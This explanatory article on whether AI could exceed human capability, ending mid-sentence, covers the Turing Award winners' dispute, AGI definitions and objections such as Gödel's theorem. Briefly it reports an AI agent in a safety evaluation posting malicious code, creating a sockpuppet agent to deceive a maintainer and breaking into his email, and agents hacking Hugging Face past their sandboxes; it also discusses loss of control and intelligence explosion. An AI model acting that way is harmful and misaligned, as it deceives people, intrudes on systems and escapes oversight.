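# Could AI become more capable than people? How experts disagree, and why the 2018 Turing Award winners parted ways

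## The three winners and the four questions on which experts divide

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun did much of the founding work on deep learning, the technique behind almost all of today's artificial intelligence. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave them the 2018 Turing Award, which computer scientists treat as their Nobel Prize. The three now disagree in public about where deep learning leads. Hinton and Bengio expect machines that outthink people, and fear that nobody will know how to control them. LeCun thinks that the leading kind of AI is a dead end and that many of the fears are overblown. All three know the technology about as well as anyone alive, so an outsider cannot decide who is right by comparing their expertise.

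### A shared body of work

Deep learning uses neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain. *Neural Net Worth* (Communications of the ACM, 2019) recounts that the idea of using them to achieve artificial intelligence was in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972. The few people who persisted tended to know one another. According to GeekWire, LeCun did his postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. All three later joined the same research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute.

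Most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s. A group brought together by CIFAR revived them around 2006, and in 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate in a contest to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. Computer vision specialists soon dropped their older methods. ACM (2019) honoured the three winners for conceptual and engineering work that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing".

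### How a neural network learns

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs in *Deep learning*, a review for *Nature*. A training procedure adjusts them automatically. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

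A network with a single weight is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies its input by the weight, and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2, which is 4 too low. A common rule changes the weight by the error times the input times a small step size, here 0.1. That gives 4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the weight rises to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, leaving an error of 2.4. Another round raises the weight to 2.28 and reduces the error to 1.44. Each round removes 40% of the remaining error, so the weight approaches 3, although no programmer wrote an instruction to multiply by three.

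Networks in practical use work on the same principle at a much larger scale. In 2015 a typical one had hundreds of millions of weights and learned from hundreds of millions of examples, a small batch at a time. Researchers then tested it on examples left out of its training, because a network that has only memorised its training examples is of little use.

The word "deep" refers to layers, each working on the output of the one below. LeCun and colleagues explained why layers are needed by comparing a white wolf with a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have almost no pixels in common, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose may match closely, so a program that compares raw pixels will sort them wrongly. In a deep network, the first layer typically comes to respond to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to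 parts of objects. Because the training procedure finds these features by itself, deep learning needs very little engineering by hand, and the 2015 review predicted that it could therefore easily turn more computing power and data into better results.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, units about the length of a short word, and the network learns to predict the next one. The text contains the right answer, so nobody needs to label it, and the errors are used to adjust the weights as in the example above. Further training usually follows. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers can also connect the model to tools, so that it can run a program or send a message, take in the result and choose the next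 step. An AI system that pursues a goal through several actions in this way is called an agent.

### What the three agreed on in 2021

The winners wrote one more paper together, the lecture that goes with the prize. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) observed that language models improved as they grew. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. They expected larger models to improve further, but held that deep learning had fundamental deficiencies "that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". The main ones were that networks needed far more examples or trials than a person does to learn a task, and that they performed badly when conditions differed from those of their training. Networks were also good at what people do without effort, such as recognising a face, but their use for tasks that require a deliberate sequence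 of steps was "still in its infancy".

LeCun still argues much as that paper did. It noted that people learn to drive in a few hours of practice and asked how they learn so much from observation. At a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, yet there is still no car that drives itself everywhere, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). Of the items on the 2021 list, however, machines have since gained most in deliberate reasoning. The paper's wording is consistent with both developments, since "scaling alone" does not cover scaling combined with new kinds of training.

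In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* (NDTV, 2026) that AI systems are already better mathematicians than all mathematics professors. AI agents also carry out long plans on the internet, including plans that nobody wanted. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent to pose as a satisfied user, and broke into the maintainer's email. The physical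 world remains much harder for AI, and LeCun pointed out in Seoul that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without any training.

### Three careers since the award

At the time of the award, Hinton worked at Google, LeCun at Facebook (now Meta) and Bengio at the University of Montreal. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, as CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023). He shared the Nobel Prize in physics the following year.

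Bengio is still a professor in Montreal. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admitted that he had long treated catastrophic risks as a remote problem that others would fix in time, and said he changed his mind when ChatGPT was released. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe and trustworthy advanced AI, and he now directs its research. The governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

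LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. Two of the three winners now run organisations that grew out of their side of the argument. AMI Labs makes sense if language models fall short, and LawZero makes sense if AI is dangerous on its present course.

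### Four questions inside one dispute

"Will AI become more capable than people?" sounds like a single question. The experts who argue about it are answering at least four:

- Possibility: could machines exceed people at all?
- Timing: if so, when?
- Route: by which technique?
- Control: would people stay in charge of such machines?

Answering yes to one of the four questions does not settle the next. People knew from birds that flight was possible, but for thousands of years they could not tell when humans would fly. Two researchers may both expect machines to overtake people within ten years while one bets on larger language models and the other on a design that does not exist yet. Someone who knew both the date and the design would still not know whether anyone could control the result. For example, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence, meaning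 AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, "is arriving", and also, as Common Dreams reports, that people can keep their agency if the whole industry changes course.

The answers to the four questions depend on one another, which is why the questions are so easy to confuse. If language models are a dead end, a date extrapolated from their progress is of little use. If the date is far off, there is more time to work on control. A researcher may therefore be calm because they think the machines are a long way off or because they think the machines will be manageable, and only the second is an opinion about control. In much of their public quarrel, the winners are addressing different questions. Hinton warned in Toronto in November 2026 that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things". LeCun said in Seoul that robots cannot match a child. Both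 can be true, because Hinton's claim is about control and LeCun's is about timing and route.

Sorted by question, the positions of the three in December 2026 look like this:

| Question | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing | In about 3 to 10 years | Gives no date; progress has beaten expectations | Gives no date; "a huge gap" remains |
| Route | AI that writes and improves its own code | AI that takes over AI research | World models; language models are a dead end |
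| Control | Nobody yet knows how to keep it | People are already losing it | People can keep it with competent engineering |

The three winners agree on the question in the first row. LeCun wrote in a 2019 post, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that all three entered the field partly because they wanted to build intelligent machines. The phrase "gap to fill" describes unfinished work rather than a barrier. Hinton told the Toronto audience that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that networks smarter than people would be a good thing. They argued little about whether such networks could exist.

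On timing, only Hinton has given a range of dates that could prove wrong, about 2029 to 2036. He gave it in an American television interview, which the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers"* (2026), Bengio says progress has exceeded researchers' expectations but names no year. LeCun doesn't name one either, so "not soon" is an inference from his examples, though a fairly safe one.

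The sharpest technical disagreement is over how AI could become more capable than people. LeCun left Meta to build world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster (covered by Stan, 2026, in *The window for action may close*). If this warning is right, language models are a dead end only if they also fall short as researchers. LeCun could be correct about what they lack but wrong about how much it matters, because machines that do research well enough could find the missing piece themselves.

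They disagree most bitterly about controlling AI. Hinton likens human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and he accepts other researchers' estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He still rejects the label "doomer". Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* (2026) reports that he proposes an agency like the one that licenses medicines in the United States. Before releasing a model, companies would have to show the agency that the model does more good than harm. Bengio wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms and sees autonomous agents as the central threat.

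LeCun has "zero concerns" about the same agents. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person directing the attack. Interviewed for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed the people who had built the agents' sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right about the July attack. But Hinton worries about systems far more intelligent than the people who build the sandboxes, and a better sandbox for today's agents would be only weak evidence that those systems could be contained.

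## What it means for a machine to be more capable than people

All four questions compare machines with people, and the result depends on what is measured. A calculator beats every human at long division, but nobody would call it more capable than a person. Researchers have proposed many accounts of what else a machine would need, including rival ones from two of the three winners. Bengio co-wrote a test that scores AI systems against a well-educated adult, while a paper LeCun co-wrote rejects tests of this kind.

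*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, describes two main ways in which definitions differ. First, some concern what a machine can already do, and others what it can learn to do. This choice can reverse a ranking. A chess computer plays superbly but learns nothing else, while a newborn baby can do almost nothing yet, but will learn to talk, cook and perhaps play chess. Second, definitions differ in which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do.

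### Yardsticks based on performance

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concern what a machine can do. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both definitions. Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is a higher standard still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition included in the collection in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the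 north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled human. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can reach each level either in a narrow field or in general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a narrow Virtuoso, while the chatbots of 2024 were general but only Emerging, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). Morris and colleagues judge a system only by its results, not by how it gets them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "narrow" and "general" are too coarse, and propose five grades of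 breadth.

The test that Bengio co-wrote is more detailed. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a machine as an AGI once it has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition that guides the design of most major intelligence tests, and adapted tasks that psychologists use on people. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the score, and a system with 100% would be an AGI. Two of OpenAI's models scored as follows:

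| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

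Newer models have overtaken both, but the unevenness of the scores matters more here than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, such as the plot of a film or a user's correction. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also left out specialised professional know-how.

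An average can hide such gaps. A student with marks of 100 and 0 has the same average as one with 50 and 50. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two marks multiplied together, gives the first student 0 and the second 50. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores with a range of averages, from the ordinary one to others that penalise weak spots more than the geometric mean does. GPT-5 dropped to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. People have to judge how heavily to penalise a weak spot, because the data don't determine it. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to hold any job, but a company can get plenty of work out of a model with the same defect by keeping notes for it.

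Psychologists use "general intelligence" in yet another sense, to describe the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically explains 40–60% of the differences in people's scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in language models' scores on four standard tests. It explained 92% of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from late 2024 on, when developers began training them to reason at length. The later group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. If the drop is real, the models' abilities are becoming more uneven as they improve, though by this measure the models are still at least as "general" as people.

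### Yardsticks based on learning

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a computer program. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a job. It gives the agent observations and rewards, and the agent has to find out what earns the rewards. Their formula adds up the agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

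Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor. They argue that a good learner prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, and that the measure should reward this.

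Suppose one agent earns a perfect score in a single environment that takes 20 bits to describe, and zero in all others. Its intelligence is 2^(−20), about one in a million. Another agent earns only 0.1, but in an environment that takes 10 bits, so its intelligence is 0.1 × 2^(−10), about one in ten thousand. The second agent is rated roughly a hundred times as intelligent. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a crude program that keeps a tally of which actions have brought rewards. They are unsure about people, whose brains are "quite specialised" for handling the human senses, and wonder whether some learning programs might do about as well. Nobody can check, because no program can calculate K for every environment, so the formula is a precise definition of what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence but not a usable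 test.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet (2019) measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argues that skill alone can mislead because developers can raise it with unlimited training data or by building in the answers. If two systems reach the same skill, he considers the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice more intelligent, especially when the new tasks differ a lot from the old ones. A fair comparison must therefore account for what each system knew beforehand.

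Chollet uses people as the reference point but does not think their intelligence is general in any absolute sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus, and minds have similar limits. For example, people do nearly as well as possible when asked for the shortest route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet sees no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper limit.

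### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, go further and drop the word "general". They argue that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way" because evolution shaped it for survival in the physical world, and that people overlook its limits because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. As evidence they cite Moravec's paradox: walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

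The example shows that the best human performance can be far below the best possible. It is weaker evidence that people are not general, because a mind can learn many kinds of things and still be beatable at each of them. People did not evolve to play chess, yet they invented the game and Carlsen learned it. Chollet agrees that humans are specialised, but calls it remarkable that they can learn things as remote from their origins as the piano and linear algebra.

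Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a program might see the first two digits of a string of three 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, a 0 follows each opening pair as often as a 1, so every method of guessing is right half the time. A method can do better only if some strings are more common than others and the method suits the common ones. They infer that no machine can be good at literally everything, and that every real intelligence has to specialise.

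The theorem alone does not justify this inference, because it treats all problems as equally likely, and Chollet notes that problems in the actual universe are not. Legg and Hutter had already given a similar reply in 2007, since their formula gives more weight to simple environments. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a machine with finite energy could devote almost none to each task if it divided its effort among infinitely many. This argument assumes that every task must be learned separately, but they grant that learning one task can help with another when the two share a structure. Universal intelligence is a scale, so a machine can score higher than people without being good at everything.

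Before the paper appeared, LeCun had argued publicly that people are not general, and Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers brains "extremely general" in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thinks a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, agreed with Hassabis.

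Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time, memory or attention, so a brain can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They are right that being general in the Turing-machine sense proves little, since an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be general in that sense too. But Hassabis has a good point about breadth, because that fraction includes nearly everything people care about. Both sides accept that people can learn an enormous variety of things, though not everything, and they disagree about whether to call this "general".

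In place of AGI, the paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot. It would be judged by how fast it learns new skills. The paper argues that a goal should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that older definitions fall short of this. It says universal intelligence is not feasible, OpenAI's definition would require an endless list of tests, and the definitions from Chollet and from Hendrycks and colleagues wrongly call human intelligence general.

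SAI has some of the same problems. Showing that a machine can learn any human task would still require testing it on a great many of them, and LeCun and his co-authors don't say what makes a task useful. Speed of learning also means little without Chollet's allowance for prior knowledge, since a machine already trained on similar tasks will seem to learn quickly. The complaint against Hendrycks and colleagues is mostly about the label, since their test would work the same way if its goal were called "human-level AI". LeCun and his co-authors reply that a field should choose the name of its goal carefully, because people who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate them.

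### The Riemann proof and the self-driving car

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a hard case for all of these definitions. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative had run it through several independent checkers and certified it as correct.

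According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics and devised a substitute for a technique that does not work for whole numbers. Claude worked out crucial steps that Alpöge has not yet mastered, and he wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". An earlier attempt by a research version of Claude had failed, though Anthropic says it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the points the hypothesis describes behave as Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

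On 22 November Musk wrote on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns* has the exact words). He did not say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out. LeCun replied, much as he had argued in Seoul, that there is still no "level-5" car, one that drives itself in all conditions. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, he wrote, while the car makers have billions of hours of data. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", NDTV (2026) reports. On the same facts, the yardsticks give these results:

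| Yardstick | The Riemann proof | No level-5 car | Is Musk right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | One success among infinitely many environments | One failure among infinitely many | Nobody can calculate it |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | A truly new problem, solved after vast training | Strong evidence of slow learning | Not shown |
| Levels of AGI | Near or at the top of the narrow scale | One task among many | Not in general |
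| *A Definition of AGI* | Adds nothing to the score | Does not count directly | Outside the scale |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | One domain, though a very hard one | A gap, if driving counts as cognitive | Not yet |
| SAI | Evidence of superhuman skill in one field | A human task not yet learned | No |

On the test that Bengio co-wrote, GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a proof that eluded people for 167 years could not raise a model's score. The test does not include driving, although it covers parts of it, such as visual perception and reaction time. Its scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult, so even a perfect score would not establish superintelligence.

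Chollet's measure suits LeCun best, but LeCun's comparison leaves out what the teenager learned before driving. As one user replied, the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, which is about 100,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. A billion hours of driving data is still 10,000 times as much, so LeCun's point still holds. The lack of a level-5 self-driving car is weaker evidence than the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive. In ZDNet's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, from 2022, LeCun conceded that level-5 cars might arrive without any common sense, through an enormous amount of engineering. By his own account, such a car would not prove that machines learn as people do. Machines have also improved at learning new puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a test built on Chollet's ideas, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% according to Fourati, and the newest models solve nearly all of it.

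Alexandr Wang of Meta makes a better argument for Musk's side than Musk did. He thinks that proving the Riemann hypothesis took more intellect than almost anything in other fields. He argues in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that AI still lacks specialised knowledge and context in those fields, because "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". This assumes that difficulty is a single scale with mathematics at the top. Moravec's paradox suggests otherwise, at least for physical tasks, but the assumption is more plausible for work done at a computer.

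The dispute is therefore partly about words, namely whether the machines of November 2026 should be called "superintelligence" and whether people should be called "general". Neither Musk nor LeCun contested the other's facts. If "superintelligence" means surpassing people in their hardest intellectual pursuit, Musk has a strong case, although a human helped. If it means surpassing them at nearly everything, including driving and housework, he is wrong. No definition can settle the disagreement between Wang and LeCun over whether the abilities behind the proof will soon carry over to the rest of what people do, or whether that will take a different kind of machine.

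LeCun rejects the term AGI, but he said in April 2024 that "Eventually, machines will surpass human intelligence", adding that it would take a while (Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*). In June 2026 he hoped that AMI Labs' systems would get "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). The paper he had co-written four months earlier set a higher goal than most definitions of AGI: a machine that can learn to beat people at everything they do, and also learn useful things that no person can.

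## Whether machines could exceed people at all

LeCun's goal makes sense only if a machine can surpass people in the first place. All three winners think it can, but some philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists disagree. The argument for possibility has three premises:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it produces intelligence.
2. A machine could do what the brain does, either by copying it or by another method.
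3. The human level is not a ceiling for machines.

Anyone who accepts all three should accept that machines could exceed people.

### The case for the three premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out a longer version of the argument in three steps. Engineers first build a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person, then one more intelligent than the smartest person alive, and finally one as far beyond that person as people are beyond mice. Only the first two steps are needed for machines to exceed people. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see the first step, human-level AI, within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half.

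Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. The first is that the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that obey physical laws. A computer can in principle simulate such parts as closely as anyone likes, so it could imitate a brain well enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck.

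Dualists hold that the mind is partly nonphysical, so they reject the idea that the brain is only a physical system. This objection blocks the argument only if the nonphysical part influences what people do and engineers cannot imitate it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for a form this strong, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

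The step beyond the human level needs a separate argument, because a perfect copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original. Chalmers argues that most other ways of building AI leave room for improvement, because programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning procedure or train it for longer. The human level would be a ceiling only if people were about as intelligent as anything can be, or if human designers could build their equals but nothing better. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible. Chess programs have already exceeded people in at least one intellectual pursuit.

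Machines also have advantages that do not depend on better ideas. A program that worked as well as a scientist but ten times as fast would do a year's research in about five weeks. Its owners could give it more memory, or run a thousand copies on a thousand problems. Copying is central to Hinton's comparison of digital and biological computing. A fast enough team of human-level programs would outdo people by any measure of performance, although Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence.

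### Exceeding people without an intelligence explosion

Chalmers's last step, from a machine somewhat cleverer than people to one vastly cleverer, is more controversial. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. This would lead to the intelligence explosion that Hinton and Bengio warned of in September 2026.

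Whether it would happen depends on how much each generation of machines can improve the next. Suppose intelligence has a numerical scale and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 100 generations, the machines would be nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as at the start. But Chalmers concedes that returns might diminish, with a gain of 10% followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, the total gain would never reach 22%.

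In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each later advance takes more effort. Progress is also limited by its slowest part. If half the time in a research project goes on physical experiments, AI that does the other half instantly will only double the project's speed.

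Thorstad also draws an objection from the history of computer hardware. Nick Bostrom had suggested that machine intelligence was doubling every 18 months, and considered a scenario in which improvement gets easier as systems grow more powerful. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he answers that over the last fifty years, better hardware has produced smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. This suggests that improvement has been getting harder.

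These are good reasons not to assume an explosion will happen, but they don't rule one out, because the number of AI researchers at work could grow faster than the problems get harder. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do. The objections also don't show that machines can't exceed people. A machine 22% more intelligent than the most intelligent human would exceed people even if nobody could ever build a better one.

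### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that no computer can match the human mind relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns any set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, that covers basic arithmetic, and that is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such set, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that amounts to "these rules do not prove this statement". If the rules proved it, they would contradict themselves, so they cannot prove it, which makes the statement true.

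The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this puts people above any machine. Every computer follows a set of rules, he reasoned, so there is always a true statement it cannot prove, but a human mathematician who studies the rules can see that the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably quantum ones. The argument still has supporters. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) lists it first among challenges to the theory that the mind is a kind of computation.

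The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the mathematician can see only that *if* the rules are consistent, the statement is true. A computer can prove that too. To drop the "if", the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know this about rules complicated enough to match a human mind. Experts have been wrong about far simpler rules. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in 1902. Human reasoning may not be consistent either, and Gödel's theorem does not limit a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them, as people do.

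Even if Penrose is right about computers, other kinds of machine would still be possible. Chalmers notes that Penrose regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes.

The theorem also matters little in practice when comparing computers with people. It guarantees that a computer will miss some truths, but not that it will miss the ones people care about or can find. The limit did not affect Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since the finished proof is written in Lean, which itself works by a fixed set of rules.

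### Bodily skill and complex systems

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, based his objection on everyday skill rather than mathematics. In a 1972 book, he argued that experts do not work by following rules. An experienced driver brakes by a feel for the situation rather than by calculation, and that feel comes from having a body and moving around in the world.

A program that works by rules also faces the "frame problem". After every action, it has to work out which of countless facts have changed and which of those matter. Someone who moves a cup does not check whether the walls have changed colour. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes how the philosopher Jerry Fodor later used the frame problem against computer models of the mind. Solving the problem in its general form would take any computer an unfeasible amount of time. But nobody claims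 that people always solve it exactly, so a machine would not have to either.

Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, which relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a neural network. A neural network can learn to tell a Samoyed from a wolf without a programmer writing a rule for it. Dreyfus's point about the body still applies to systems that learn mainly from text, and LeCun's complaints about robots have a similar basis. That point is a reason to give machines cameras and limbs, or realistic simulations to practise in, but it does not show that they could never acquire the skills.

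In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that computers can only carry out mathematics, so a machine with human intelligence would need an adequate mathematical model of the human mind. They think no such model is possible because the mind, like the weather, belongs to a complex system. Such systems exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and keep producing new kinds of behaviour. Records of such a system's past behaviour are therefore not a representative sample of its future behaviour, and no model based on them will be good enough.

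Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can predict in detail what a person will do. But their argument is weak in assuming that engineers must model the mind to match it. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and the programs that beat the world's best chess players contain no model of a grandmaster's brain. A system can also cope with complexity without making exact predictions. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain at noon three weeks from now, but they can give a useful probability. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) applies the theory of computation to this idea and argues that machine-learning models handle complex systems using probability.

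Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines will not master human language. Current models can hold a conversation on almost any subject, which counts against that prediction, though they could answer that conversing is not yet mastery.

### The claim that human behaviour is too hard to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a more recent objection, with a formal proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that the mind may be a form of computation and that a machine version is possible in principle, but argue that making one by learning from data is "intractable", meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish. For example, a situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 variants, or about 10^30. A computer checking a billion of them a second would need about 40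 trillion years.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a perfect record of situations and of how people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies this condition:

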